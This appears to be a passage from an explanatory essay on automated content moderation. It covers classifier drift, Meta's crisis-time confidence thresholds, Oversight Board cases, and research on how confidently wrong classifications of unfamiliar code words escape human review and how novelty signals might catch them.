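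Both classifiers got worse, so the fall from 0.655 to 0.473 isn't all due to outdated training data. The gap between them is a better measure of that effect. It averaged about 0.04 up to February and 0.10 from March, when "corona" became one of the most frequent new words in the comments, so the abrupt part of the decline is roughly 0.06. This may be an underestimate, because only about a third of the second classifier's training comments came from the test months.

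The errors also seem to have become more lopsided, judging by the precision and recall figures. The published scores are apparently averages over abusive and acceptable comments, because many of the F1 values lie below both precision and recall, while F1 for a single class always lies between them. Between January and March, the older classifier's F1 fell by 0.116 but its recall fell by only 0.052. The classifier may have begun to favor one label, or the mix of comments may have changed, in addition to some real loss of ability to tell abusive comments from acceptable ones.

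Gradual decline can be as large as a sudden drop. Justen and colleagues also divided their data into five blocks of four months, trained a classifier on each and tested it on the others. F1 fell by up to 0.31 on later blocks but changed little on earlier ones, perhaps because news coverage keeps referring to old stories. They cite an earlier study in which Florio and colleagues trained two models on Italian tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on each month from September 2018 to February 2019. Over those six months, a version of BERT lost 0.227 F1 points and a simpler model lost 0.284. Justen and colleagues count this decline, which predates the pandemic, as steady. By contrast, they describe classifiers of vaccine opinions whose performance dropped by about 20% in early 2020.

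The newspaper classifiers were simple by current standards. They used the 3,000 most frequent words and word pairs as their input, so a classifier trained before the pandemic had probably never learned anything about "corona" or "lockdown". A language model can also use the surrounding words, so its accuracy might fall less. The study measured accuracy but not confidence, so we don't know whether the scores of misjudged comments moved towards 0.5, where a platform would send them to a reviewer.

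### Meta's comment filters after 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas led an attack on Israel that killed about 1,200 people, and its fighters took roughly 240 hostages. Israel responded with a military campaign in Gaza. In the three days after the attack, Meta removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 pieces of content (UPI, 2023).

Meta also changed the threshold at which Instagram hid comments. It normally hid a comment as hateful only when its systems were 80% certain that the comment broke the rules. After the attack, it lowered the threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East. Hateful comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories, so managers later lowered it to 25% only there. Some employees objected in an internal forum that this contradicted Meta's public promise to apply its rules equally. The Wall Street Journal article *Inside Meta, Debate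 Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), by Schechner, Horwitz and colleagues, describes these decisions. US Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted its figures in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 14 December 2023.

Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports that a Meta spokesperson said more comments from Palestinians broke the rules, so the company needed a lower threshold to get the same results as in other regions. The lower threshold may have left a similar amount of abuse visible everywhere, but it also meant that Instagram hid a harmless comment with a score of 0.30 if it came from the West Bank and showed one with the same score if it came from Tel Aviv.

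### The case for lower thresholds

In quiet times, a post with a harm score of 0.6 goes to a reviewer. When the queue is full, nobody reviews it, and the platform must choose whether to leave it up or remove it. If 10,000 unreviewed posts have a calibrated score of 0.6, leaving them all up produces 6,000 misses, and removing them all produces 4,000 false alarms. If both errors are equally bad, removal is the better choice.

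More generally, let *M* be the cost of a miss, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *p* the true probability of harm. Without a reviewer, removal does less damage when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and if a miss is three times as bad, it is 0.25. A threshold of 0.9 would make sense only if a false alarm were nine times as bad as a miss, or if people were available to review what falls below it. Meta used similar reasoning when it told the Oversight Board that, with limited capacity for human review, it accepted more false alarms to avoid misses.

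Platforms also have milder options than removal. Meta's *How We Adapt Our Systems In Response To Heightened Risk* (2022) explains that the company may show a post to fewer people while it takes more time to review it. A mistaken demotion harms the user less than a mistaken removal, but it is harder to notice. Meta told the campaign group Human Rights Watch that users outside the EU could not appeal against such demotions.

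### Choosing a threshold and correcting a score

A drop in a threshold can have two explanations. If Meta's scores were calibrated throughout, the company changed its priorities. By the formula above, a threshold of 80% implies that wrongly hiding a comment is four times as bad as missing a hateful one. At 40%, a miss is one and a half times as bad as a wrongly hidden comment, and at 25% it is three times as bad.

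Alternatively, Meta's priorities may have stayed the same while hateful comments became more common and the scores became too low. The odds of harm must have risen sixfold for a score of 0.40 to mean a true probability of 0.80, and twelvefold for a score of 0.25 to mean the same.

The public explanations support both readings. Meta told the Board that it wanted to prioritise safety, which sounds like a change in priorities. The spokesperson explained the 25% threshold by citing a higher share of harmful comments, which sounds more like a correction. Ynetnews mentions a five- to tenfold rise in comments, but it's unclear whether this means hateful comments or all comments. If all kinds of comment rose equally, the share of hateful ones didn't change, and the rise was no reason to correct the scores.

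Reviewing a sample of comments scored just above 0.40 would show whether the scores were calibrated. If about 80% of them broke the rules, the scores were too low and the lower threshold corrected for that. If about 40% did, the scores were calibrated and Meta had accepted more false alarms. If only 10% did, the scores were far too high, and nine out of ten of these comments should have stayed visible. Human Rights Watch noted at the time that Meta did not publish error rates for its automated systems.

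Meta may not have had such a sample for every language. Schechner and colleagues reported that its tools performed poorly on the Palestinian Arabic dialect and sometimes lacked enough Hebrew data to work well. The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024) cites internal documents indicating that Meta had a system for evaluating its moderation in Arabic but not in Hebrew. A score of 0.40 could therefore have meant different things in the two languages.

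### The hospital video and the hostage video

Two Oversight Board decisions describe Meta's thresholds for removing posts, which are separate from its thresholds for hiding comments, but give no percentages. Meta lowered the model confidence required to remove content from Israel and Gaza, in any language, for graphic violence, hate speech, incitement, or bullying. It had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December 2023, about nine weeks after the attack. Its 2022 policy was to end such measures once the signals it monitors return to normal and the risk has subsided.

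The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision concerns an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza. Meta's systems removed it in November under a rule against visible internal organs in such videos. The system automatically rejected the user's appeal because the models indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. No person had looked at the video. After the Board took up the case, Meta said it could not conclusively determine that the video showed internal organs, called it borderline, and restored it with a warning screen.

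The Oversight Board thought that the lower threshold may have contributed to the mistake. But if the model was highly confident, it might have removed the video under the old threshold too. In that case the cause was an unjustifiably high score, and restoring the old threshold would not have helped. Using the model's own confidence to decide the appeal made matters worse, because the second check would tend to repeat the first one's error. Still, even a well-calibrated model makes some confident errors, so one bad decision can't show that the model was overconfident in general.

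Meta told the Board that even a video with visible organs should have stayed up behind a warning screen, because the user had posted it to raise awareness. The automated systems did not seem able to recognise this purpose and apply a warning screen, so the model might have been right that the footage was graphic and still have produced the wrong decision.

In the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* decision, the model's score probably mattered much less. The video shows a woman begging her kidnappers for her life. A user posted it on Facebook about a week after the attack, urging people to watch it to understand what had happened. Meta had added the footage to its matching database, so its systems automatically removed identical videos. Even an almost certain match can lead to the wrong outcome if the rules change.

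| Date in 2023 | Meta's rule for videos of the kidnappings |
|---|---|
| 7 October | Remove them, whatever the purpose |
| About 20 October | Allow them with a warning screen for news, condemnation, awareness or calls for release, but only from accounts entitled to extra review |
| 16 November | Allow them from all accounts on the same terms, if posted after this date |
| 5 December | Announce the change publicly |

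The correct label for the same footage changed. At first Meta worried about the hostages' dignity and about people using the videos to celebrate the attack. Then families, news organizations and the Israeli government began sharing them to raise awareness. Meta delayed the wider exception partly because it was unsure whether it had enough reviewers. The Oversight Board found that the original removal followed the rules at the time, but that Meta should have changed those rules sooner. A model that kept removing these videos could have scored perfectly on a calibration check against labels from the first week.

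The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, and it approved of Meta's choice not to penalise the accounts of users whose posts were removed through matching. But it rejected the argument that safety justifies removing graphic footage posted to document possible war crimes. It also noted that the hospital video posed different problems from those of the first days after the attack, when terrorists were broadcasting their atrocities on social media. This difference is a reason to review emergency thresholds often, even while the war continues.

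### Complaints about removals

Human Rights Watch asked the public for examples of censorship of any viewpoint on Israel and Palestine. For *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023), its researchers reviewed 1,285 reports received by 28 November and accepted 1,050 as cases of undue removal or suppression. Of these, 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestine and one involved support for Israel. The group cautions that this distribution "does not necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship".

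People chose whether to send in their cases, and those who already followed the group or felt wronged were more likely to do so. The collection also has no count of correct removals, so it can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate, and the researchers did not have the models' scores. The cases show that wrongful removals and restrictions happened many times, but not at what rate or how confident the models were.

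The lower removal thresholds can't explain all the cases either, because Meta applied them to content from Israel and Gaza, whereas the cases came from more than 60 countries and were mostly in English. Human Rights Watch blames heavy reliance on automation, but also a broad ban on praising organizations that Meta classes as dangerous, inconsistent exceptions for newsworthy posts, and government requests for removals.

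In more than 300 cases in the collection, users showed that they had been unable to appeal. Meta told the group that in busy periods it may not always be able to review everything. The shortage of reviewers that justifies lower thresholds therefore also makes the extra mistakes they cause harder to reverse. Users also sent in examples of harmful content that moderation missed. In one case, Instagram received a complaint about a comment on turning Gaza into a parking lot and left the comment up.

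### Riots in 2024 and a war in 2025

Harmful posts can also stay up in a crisis because emergency measures come too late. After a fatal stabbing in Southport, England, on 29 July 2024, false claims about the attacker helped set off anti-immigrant riots. Users reported three Facebook posts that supported the riots. According to the Oversight Board's *New Cases Involve Posts Shared in Support of the UK Riots*, Meta's automated tools kept all three up and then rejected the users' appeals, and no person assessed any of the posts.

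Meta started its crisis protocol, a set of emergency measures, in response to the riots and named the UK a high-risk location on 6 August. All three posts were online by then, and the Board said the response came too late, as LBC reported in *Oversight Board overturns Facebook decision to leave up posts about summer riots*. The Board later overturned the decisions to leave the posts up and asked Meta for clearer criteria for starting the protocol. The models' scores aren't public, so it's unclear whether a lower removal threshold would have caught the posts. It would have if they had scored 0.6, but not if they had scored 0.02.

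Two days into the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a Facebook page with 161,000 followers posted a video that seemed to show widespread destruction in the Israeli city of Haifa. The video was almost certainly AI-generated, and it received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it a total of nine times, but Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review, according to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026).

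Another model, a misinformation classifier, did put the video in the queue for outside fact-checkers on the day it appeared. They never reviewed it, because Meta regularly flags more potential misinformation than they can check. In this queue the failure came after the model's decision, so better calibration alone would not have been enough. Better error ranking might have moved the video up the queue, but only if the fact-checkers worked in order of score.

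Lowering the removal threshold would also have been the wrong remedy. The Board agreed with Meta that the video did not break the rule on misinformation that risks imminent violence, but it wanted a label warning users of a high risk of deception. Only Meta's in-house policy teams could apply that label, and nobody had sent them the video. They examined it after the Board chose the case and decided it was too late for a label to be useful.

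## How unfamiliar posts bypass human review

The Haifa video entered a queue, but nobody reviewed it. A post that a model confidently misjudges as harmless enters a queue only if a user reports it. Following one day's posts through an invented platform shows that hardly any of the platform's own figures would change when a new code word appears.

### One day's posts, with and without a new term

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts a day and uses thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9. The system allows 94,000 posts with an average harm score of 0.005, sends 5,000 to reviewers and removes 1,000. If the scores are perfectly calibrated and the reviewers make no mistakes, the platform misses 0.005 × 94,000 = 470 harmful posts that day, all of them among the allowed posts.

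The next day has the same mix of posts plus 500 advertisements for "zorbies". All 500 are harmful, and the model gives each a harm score of 0.03. The scores imply 0.03 × 500 = 15 extra misses, but the actual number is 500.

| | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Posts received | 100,000 | 100,500 |
| Allowed automatically | 94,000 | 94,500 |
| Sent to reviewers | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Removed automatically | 1,000 | 1,000 |
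| Coverage | 95.00% | 95.02% |
| Average harm score of allowed posts | 0.0050 | 0.0051 |
| Misses implied by the scores | 470 | 485 |
| Actual misses | 470 | 970 |

Misses have more than doubled, while every figure the platform can see has changed by about 3% or less. The review queue has not grown, because none of the new posts falls in the review band. Removals haven't changed, so appeals against them won't change. Reviewers agree with the model as often as they did the day before, because they see the same kinds of post. The number of misses implied by the model's scores does not show how much misses have risen, because the platform calculates it from the scores that are wrong.

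Even complete labels could hide the problem in an average, because confidence across all 94,500 allowed posts would exceed accuracy by only 0.005.

A chart of harm scores is the most likely to reveal the problem, since 500 posts at exactly 0.03 would form a small spike. But real advertisements vary in wording, so their scores would spread out, and 0.5% of a day's posts is probably less than the normal day-to-day variation. An increase in zorbies posts wouldn't make the problem much easier to notice. With 5,000 of them, the platform would have 5,470 misses, nearly twelve times the original number, but coverage would rise only to 95.2%.

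If the new posts had scored 0.3, the model would still have labeled them harmless, but the review queue would have grown by 10% and people would have read them all.

### Fixed thresholds and fixed review capacity

With fixed thresholds, the length of the review queue depends on what users post, not on how many reviewers are available. A platform may therefore prefer to fix the number of posts it reviews, by sorting all posts by the model's confidence and sending, for example, the 5,000 with the lowest confidence to reviewers.

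The two rules produce different results on a busy day. Suppose a riot adds 2,000 posts with a confidence of 0.6. Under fixed thresholds, the queue grows to 7,000 and some posts wait. Under fixed capacity, the queue stays at 5,000, and the system decides 2,000 posts that people would have reviewed the day before. The cut-off, which is the confidence of the last reviewed post, might fall from 0.9 to 0.8. A platform with fixed capacity should therefore monitor the cut-off, because its queue length doesn't change.

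Neither rule sends the zorbies posts to a reviewer. Suppose 3,000 of the allowed posts have harm scores between 0.03 and 0.1, and 400 of the removed posts score between 0.9 and 0.97. The model is less confident about all of these than about the zorbies posts. Reviewers would have to read 8,400 posts before reaching the first zorbies advertisement and 8,900 to see them all, 78% more than they read now.

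The idea of judging a moderation model by what it achieves with a fixed number of reviews comes from Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*. They worked at Google Research and Jigsaw. If people review a share α of all posts and always decide correctly, then

accuracy of the whole system = accuracy of the model alone + α × review efficiency

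Review efficiency is the share of reviewed posts that the model would have got wrong. Suppose that in the example the reviewed posts have an average confidence of 0.7, so the model alone would get 1,500 of them wrong, and that 50 of the 1,000 removals are false alarms. Review efficiency is then 0.3 on both days, but the accuracy of the whole system falls from 99.5% to 99.0%. All of the loss comes from posts that nobody reviewed. The platform can calculate review efficiency from its reviewers' decisions, but it can't calculate the model's accuracy without labels for those unreviewed posts.

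Kivlichan and colleagues also tested what happens when the content changes. They trained BERT classifiers on Wikipedia discussion comments from 2004 to 2015, then ran them on comments from about 50 English-language news sites from 2015 to 2017. The news comments cover other topics and contain more newly coined words and disguised spellings. These are the results for the standard classifier:

| | Wikipedia | News sites |
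|---|---|---|
| Share of toxic comments | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 96.3% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.055 | 0.025 |
| Ranking of toxic above harmless comments | 0.973 | 0.780 |
| Error ranking (precision–recall area) | 0.405 | 0.358 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the harm score and the correct label, counted as 0 or 1. The classifier's Brier score and accuracy both improved, although it had become much worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. The lower share of toxic comments can explain this. A rule that called every news comment harmless would be 97.5% accurate, which beats the classifier, and giving every comment a harm score of 0.025 would match the classifier's Brier score of 0.025. A platform that monitored only these two measures would have concluded that the model was doing better on the new content.

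The last row of the table shows how well low confidence picks out the classifier's errors. This score fell only moderately. Four more elaborate ways of estimating uncertainty, such as averaging ten separately trained models, made little difference, scoring between 0.348 and 0.371 on the news comments.

The study also compared filling the queue by lowest confidence with filling it by highest harm score. Lowest confidence gave the better overall ranking of toxic comments at every capacity from 0.1% to 20% of comments. But with a large enough capacity, the queue sorted by harm score contained more of the model's errors, and the capacity needed was smaller for the news comments. A post with a harm score of 0.03 is far down both queues.

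The assumption of perfect reviewers is also optimistic for new slang, whose risks the moderators in Mehta and Giunchiglia's study often missed.

### Labels come from reviewed posts

Platforms can also use reviewers' decisions as labels to check a model's calibration and train its successor. The language models that Meta uses for moderation were reportedly trained on such decisions. If a platform has no other labels, errors that never reach a reviewer are missing from both the calibration check and the training data.

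In the example, a calibration check would compare the harm scores of the 5,000 reviewed posts with the reviewers' decisions and find perfect agreement on both days. But all those scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The check can't estimate how many posts with a score of 0.03 are harmful, because nobody has labeled any.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) uses the term "unknown unknowns" for errors that a model makes with high confidence. It argues that active learning, in which people label the items a model classifies with low confidence, can't discover them. A review band selects posts in much the same way, so it misses these errors too.

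The effect of the next retraining depends on where the platform gets its harmless examples. If it uses only reviewed posts, the word "zorbies" doesn't occur in the new training data, so the model doesn't learn to score it differently. If the platform also treats unreviewed posts as harmless, the 500 advertisements enter the training data with the wrong label. The model may then learn to treat "zorbies" as a sign of a safe post, and its score for these advertisements could drop from 0.03 to 0.01.

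Real scores vary, so some of the advertisements would reach a reviewer, perhaps because they also mention a dosage. Their reviews would give the platform a few correct labels, but these may not be enough. If reviewers see 25 of the 500 posts and the other 475 enter the training data as harmless, only 5% of the examples with "zorbies" are labelled harmful. A model that fits those labels well would give the word a score of about 0.05, which is still below the automatic-allow threshold. Training might also link the 25 removals to the dosages, which already raised the model's scores, instead of to the new word. Training only on reviewed posts would avoid the 475 wrong labels, but the model would then learn from an unusual selection of posts.

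Unreviewed posts are a poor substitute for approved ones in another way. Samory (2021), in *On Positive Moderation Decisions*, collected more than two years of moderators' decisions from 49 Reddit communities. Researchers usually know only which comments moderators removed, so they use everything still online as harmless examples. Samory also knew which comments moderators had reviewed and approved. These approved comments resembled removed ones, and contained more anger, swearing and toxic language than comments no moderator had reviewed.

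Samory then trained simple word-based classifiers to separate removed comments from never-reviewed ones. Their median accuracy was 74% on that task but 58% at separating removed comments from approved ones. They recognised only 46% of the approved comments as acceptable, slightly worse than guessing. Part of the drop arises because the second task is harder, as even classifiers trained on approved comments reached only 66% on it. The remaining eight points come from training on never-reviewed comments instead of approved ones.

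These results concern accuracy, and they show false alarms, whereas the zorbies posts are misses. Still, they support the general point that an unreviewed post isn't equivalent to an approved one. So does one of Samory's attempts to find a better substitute, which used the most toxic unreviewed comments as harmless examples. It gave the worst results, possibly because many of those comments broke the rules and moderators hadn't seen them. The classifiers were also more likely to accept a comment if a bot rather than a person had approved it. Samory concluded that automated systems would reinforce one another's decisions, although the analysis behind this explained only about 5% of the variation.

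People can find confident errors if they search without relying on the model's confidence. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost turned this search into a game. Players looked for websites that would fool a hate speech classifier, according to *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018). Many confident errors may be systematic, with a classifier getting a whole type of input wrong. A new code word would produce this kind of error, so one player who knows the word could expose hundreds of missed posts.

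### User reports and appeals

Users can also report posts regardless of the model's confidence. Reports work best when the person who sees a post understands it, objects to it and knows how to report it. A teenager insulted in new slang may meet all three conditions, but a drug seller's customers rarely object. If users report 2% of the 500 zorbies posts, the platform receives 10 reports, which are easy to overlook among all the others.

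Reporting a post doesn't guarantee that a person will review it either, as the posts about the 2024 UK riots showed. If a platform sends reported posts back to the model that allowed them, the zorbies posts will score 0.03 again.

Reports are probably least useful to people who never see the post that harms them. Someone threatened in a private group they don't belong to can't report the threats, and the group's members may not want to. Children may not report abuse if they fear losing access to the app. When people who write in a dialect that few reviewers know report a post, reviewers may still misjudge it. No published figures seem to show how often users report coded posts compared with openly abusive ones, so the size of these gaps is unknown.

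Appeals mostly correct false alarms, such as the removal of a comment about chess, because a dealer whose advertisement stays up has no reason to complain. Complaints about rejected reports can correct misses, but only if somebody has noticed and reported the post.

Successful appeals also give the platform corrected labels for posts that scored above the removal threshold, but few corrections come back for posts below the automatic-allow threshold. Retraining on these corrections would teach the model to flag fewer posts without showing it the harmful posts it had missed.

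### Tests of selective prediction under shift

The worked example assumes that the model stays confident about zorbies. Researchers have tested models' confidence on unfamiliar material in other tasks. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a BERT model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset. They then tested it on an even mix of SQuAD questions and questions from another source, such as news articles or trivia websites. The model answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, compared with 18% to 48% for each of the five other sources.

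The model's confidence was lower on the unfamiliar questions, but not low enough to reflect how often it was wrong. At a confidence of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time on other questions. A single confidence threshold treats these answers the same way. The next table shows how much of the mixed stream the model could answer on its own at a required accuracy. In the second row, a separate small model predicts whether each answer is right. This small model was trained partly on questions from outside SQuAD, but not on any from the source used in the test.

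| Method of selection | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | 48% | 21% |
| Separate model that predicts errors | 56% | 29% |
| Perfect ranking | 75% | 67% |

When all the questions came from SQuAD, or all came from an unfamiliar source, the separate model ranked answers barely better than the question-answering model's own confidence did. The difficulty came from mixing the two, and a platform's posts are always a mix of familiar and unfamiliar material.

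Another of their tests is closer to "pancakes", the ordinary word with a new coded meaning. Some questions in a later version of SQuAD look normal but have no answer in the passage. A model trained only on answerable questions gets all of these wrong because it always gives an answer. Kamath and colleagues tried treating low confidence as a sign that a question had no answer. Even with the best threshold, the system responded correctly to only 53.1% of questions, compared with 48.9% for a simple majority rule. Low confidence was a weak signal when the difficult items looked familiar.

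Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) ran the most relevant test on online comments in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They took CivilComments, the news comments used in Kivlichan's study, and divided them into four groups by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned Christianity. As a BERT classifier declined to classify more of the comments it was least confident about, its average accuracy on the rest rose. Accuracy in the worst-performing group sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. The worst groups had a disproportionate number of confident errors.

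A calculation modeled on their analysis shows how sending uncertain decisions to human review can raise the error rate among the rest. They define a decision's margin as half the log-odds of its confidence, with a minus sign if the decision is wrong. Suppose the margins in a group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the average margin is +1, the model is right 84% of the time overall and 96% of the time when its confidence is above 0.88. If the average is −1, the model is right 16% of the time overall but only 4% of the time above 0.88. When the model gets most of a group wrong, as could easily happen with posts that use a new code word, its few correct decisions are mostly among the least confident, so review removes them and leaves a higher proportion of errors.

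Jones and colleagues found this pattern most clearly when a model identified hair color in photographs of celebrities. On a second text task, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, handing over the half of the examples where the model was least confident raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. Results on the remaining two datasets, bird photographs and chest X-rays, were mixed, like those on CivilComments. None of the tests involved new terms. The groups existed in the training data, and the models had learned misleading associations about them.

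CivilComments is also one of ten datasets in Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), *WILDS*, a widely used benchmark for distribution shift. There it tests whether a toxicity classifier is equally accurate on comments that mention different demographic groups, not whether the classifier is less confident when it is wrong. The benchmark also overstates how harmful shift typically is, because it includes only datasets on which accuracy dropped substantially. Others, including product and restaurant reviews from different periods, were tested but left out because accuracy didn't drop as much.

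*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) is the most direct study of how model confidence holds up as inputs differ more from the training data. Rabanser and Papernot measured a model's accuracy on the decisions it kept instead of abstaining. They compared this with the best accuracy that any ranking of its decisions could achieve, given its overall error rate. The model fell further below this limit as the shift grew. They concluded that abstention "no longer isolates easy inputs" and that the models become overconfident. They tested shift on artificial data points, distorted photographs, and tissue images from a hospital outside the training data, so it's uncertain how far the result applies to text.

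Part of the widening would occur even if the ranking had not become any worse, because falling accuracy alone can widen the gap. Suppose a model's confidence is useless, so that it keeps a random half of its decisions. If the model is right 95% of the time, a perfect ranking would raise the accuracy of the kept half from 95% to 100%, a gap of 5 percentage points. If shift lowers the model's overall accuracy to 70%, a perfect ranking could still reach 100%, so the gap grows to 30 points even though the ranking is no worse than before. Separately measuring how well confidence distinguishes correct decisions from errors would show how much the confidence scores themselves had deteriorated.

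### Better than random review, but not for every post

In most of these tests, selecting by confidence still works better than selecting at random. In the mixed stream that Kamath and colleagues used, the model answered about 60% of all questions correctly, which is also the accuracy that random selection would give. The 48% of answers with the highest confidence were 80% correct. On the news comments in Kivlichan's study, the classifier scored 0.36 on the error-ranking measure, while random selection would have scored about 0.04. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets that Jones and colleagues tested, and the guard that Pham and colleagues trained also did better on the items it kept.

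The model in the worked example would make 2,520 errors on the second day if it decided everything alone. Reviewing the 5,000 posts it is least confident about catches 1,500 of those errors, while reviewing 5,000 random posts would catch about 125. A platform that switched from confidence-based to purely random review would therefore almost certainly make more mistakes overall, though confidence-based review may not do better on every kind of content.

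| Errors caught by 5,000 reviews | All errors (2,520) | Zorbies posts (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Least confident posts | 1,500 | 0 |
| Random posts | about 125 | about 25 |

Selecting the posts with the lowest model confidence for review is twelve times as effective as random selection overall, but completely ineffective for the new term, "zorbies". Also reviewing a small random sample would give the platform its first labels for the term, if the reviewers understood it.

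## Signals that can recognise unfamiliar posts

Random review would turn up about 25 of the 500 zorbies advertisements. A platform could find more of them if part of its system reacted to the unfamiliar word. A novelty signal measures how much a post differs from the training data, and is calculated separately from the model's confidence in its label. Researchers have proposed several such signals, along with other warnings that an answer may be wrong, but none of the studies in this section tested any of them on newly coined slang.

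### Two different questions

If training posts were points on a map, with harmful posts in the east and harmless posts in the west, a model's confidence would depend on how far a post lies from the border between them. A post in the far west would therefore get a very high confidence, even if no training post were near it. Its distance from the nearest training posts would show that it is unfamiliar.

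| Post | Unlike the training posts? | Confidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Happy birthday Nan, cake at four" | no | 0.98 | right |
| "Somebody should teach that referee a lesson" | no | 0.55 | could be wrong |
| "Zorbies for sale, message me" | yes | 0.94 | wrong |
| "Pancakes for sale, message me" | no | 0.97 | wrong |

Low confidence picks out the referee post, and a novelty signal might pick out the zorbies post, but neither picks out the pancakes post. A new word also doesn't necessarily signal harm, because most new words are names of songs, players and products.

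### Distance from the training posts

Just before a classifier computes its raw total, it represents the post as a list of numbers, written φ(x). The platform can store the average list μ for each label and a table Σ of how the numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance compares a new post with the closest average:

D(x) = minimum over labels *i* of (φ(x) − μ_i)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_i)

The Σ⁻¹ gives a deviation more weight when training posts vary little in that direction. Suppose the list has two unrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A post that is 2 above average on only the first number has a distance of (2/2)² = 1, while a post that is 2 above average on only the second has a distance of (2/0.5)² = 16.

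Another option is the distance to the *k*-th nearest training post, which requires no assumption about how the posts are distributed. If *k* is 25, a few zorbies posts in the training data would not make the next one look familiar. Both distances take little computation because the platform produces the stored representations once, and each new post then needs only a comparison.

The weak point is the representation, because the classifier may place "zorbies for sale" right beside advertisements for toys.

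Distance is also a poor substitute for confidence. Heng and Soh (2025) tested both in *Know When to Abstain*, using a small version of BERT on Amazon product reviews. Their measure of error ranking is 0 when every wrong decision ranks below every right one, and 1 when the ranking is no better than random.

| Score used to choose what the model decides | Familiar reviews | Shifted reviews |
|---|---|---|
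| The model's own confidence | 0.368 | 0.401 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.739 | 0.750 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.686 | 0.711 |
| Likelihood ratio from Mahalanobis distances | 0.389 | 0.422 |
| The same ratio combined with confidence | 0.354 | 0.387 |

Distance was much worse than confidence at identifying errors, probably because many errors are borderline cases among ordinary reviews. Detecting unfamiliar text is a separate task, and this result doesn't show that distance fails at it.

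Tests of whether a detector can recognise unfamiliar posts can be too easy. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) mixed the text that toxicity and harm classifiers usually handle with other material, including maths problems and hostile statements from ToxiGen. In the paper's "ideal" setting, at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar text, the detector accepted none of the maths problems and 4.8% of the ToxiGen statements. A drug advertisement with one odd word is much closer to ordinary posts than a maths problem is.

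That threshold would also flag 5,000 of every 100,000 familiar posts a day, which is as many as the invented platform's reviewers already read. If the detector caught 475 of the 500 zorbies posts as well, they would make up 9% of everything it flagged, which is still about 17 times their share in a random sample.

The same search for similar posts can help the model choose a label. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), a model called Jev ranked posts better and gave better probabilities when it also received the five most similar labeled posts. But the five posts most similar to a zorbies post might be toy advertisements labeled harmless, which would reinforce the mistake.

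### Disagreement among several models

If two models give a post harm scores of 0.05 and 0.95, the average is 0.5, the same as if both had scored it 0.5. The spread of the scores, for instance their standard deviation, distinguishes this disagreement from a shared borderline score. A wide spread suggests that the training data did not determine the score.

Each added model requires more computation, and the signal fails when the models share a mistake. Five classifiers trained on the same posts would all assume by default that a post is probably harmless, and might score the zorbies post between 0.02 and 0.05. Averaging ten models made little difference in the study by Kivlichan and colleagues.

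Disagreement between models trained on different data may be a more useful signal. In the test of new Chinese terms by Cui and colleagues, GPT-4o found 56% of the harmful sentences and Gemini 3 Flash found 92%, so they must have disagreed on at least 36%. Having people review the sentences on which the models disagreed would have exposed many of GPT-4o's errors. But a platform would have to run two large models on every post, and both may fail to recognise a word coined last week.

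### Likelihood ratios

Distance treats everything unusual alike. A more useful comparison is whether a post resembles those the model gets right or those it gets wrong:

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x)

Here p_c(x) is how common posts like *x* are among the model's correct decisions, and p_w(x) is how common they are among its wrong ones. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, implies that this ratio is the best score for choosing which decisions to send to reviewers. For any share of correct decisions that a platform is willing to send, a threshold on the ratio lets the fewest wrong decisions through without review.

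Nobody knows the true p_c and p_w, so Heng and Soh estimate the ratio from distances. Let *u* be the distance to the *k*-th nearest post that the model classified correctly, and *v* the distance to the *k*-th nearest post that it got wrong. The score is ln *v* − ln *u*. These distances are made up:

| Post | *u* | *v* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday greeting | 2 | 8 | 1.39 |
| Sarcastic threat, of a kind the model often misjudges | 3 | 1 | −1.10 |
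| Zorbies post that looks unusual to the model | 20 | 22 | 0.10 |
| Zorbies post that looks like a toy advertisement | 2 | 9 | 1.50 |

If a person reviews every post that scores below 0.5, they will see the sarcastic threat and the unusual zorbies post. They won't see the zorbies post that resembles a toy advertisement, because it gets the highest trust score.

Heng and Soh's largest gains came on images. On photographs, sketches and distorted pictures, their best combination improved the error-ranking measure for an image model called CLIP from 0.387 with ordinary confidence to 0.163. Most of that gain came from the gap between the model's two highest raw totals, which reached 0.200 when used alone. With only two labels, harmful and harmless, that gap ranks posts in the same order as ordinary confidence, so it would not help a yes-or-no moderation model. On the product reviews, their only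 text test, the best combination improved the measure from 0.401 to 0.387 under shift.

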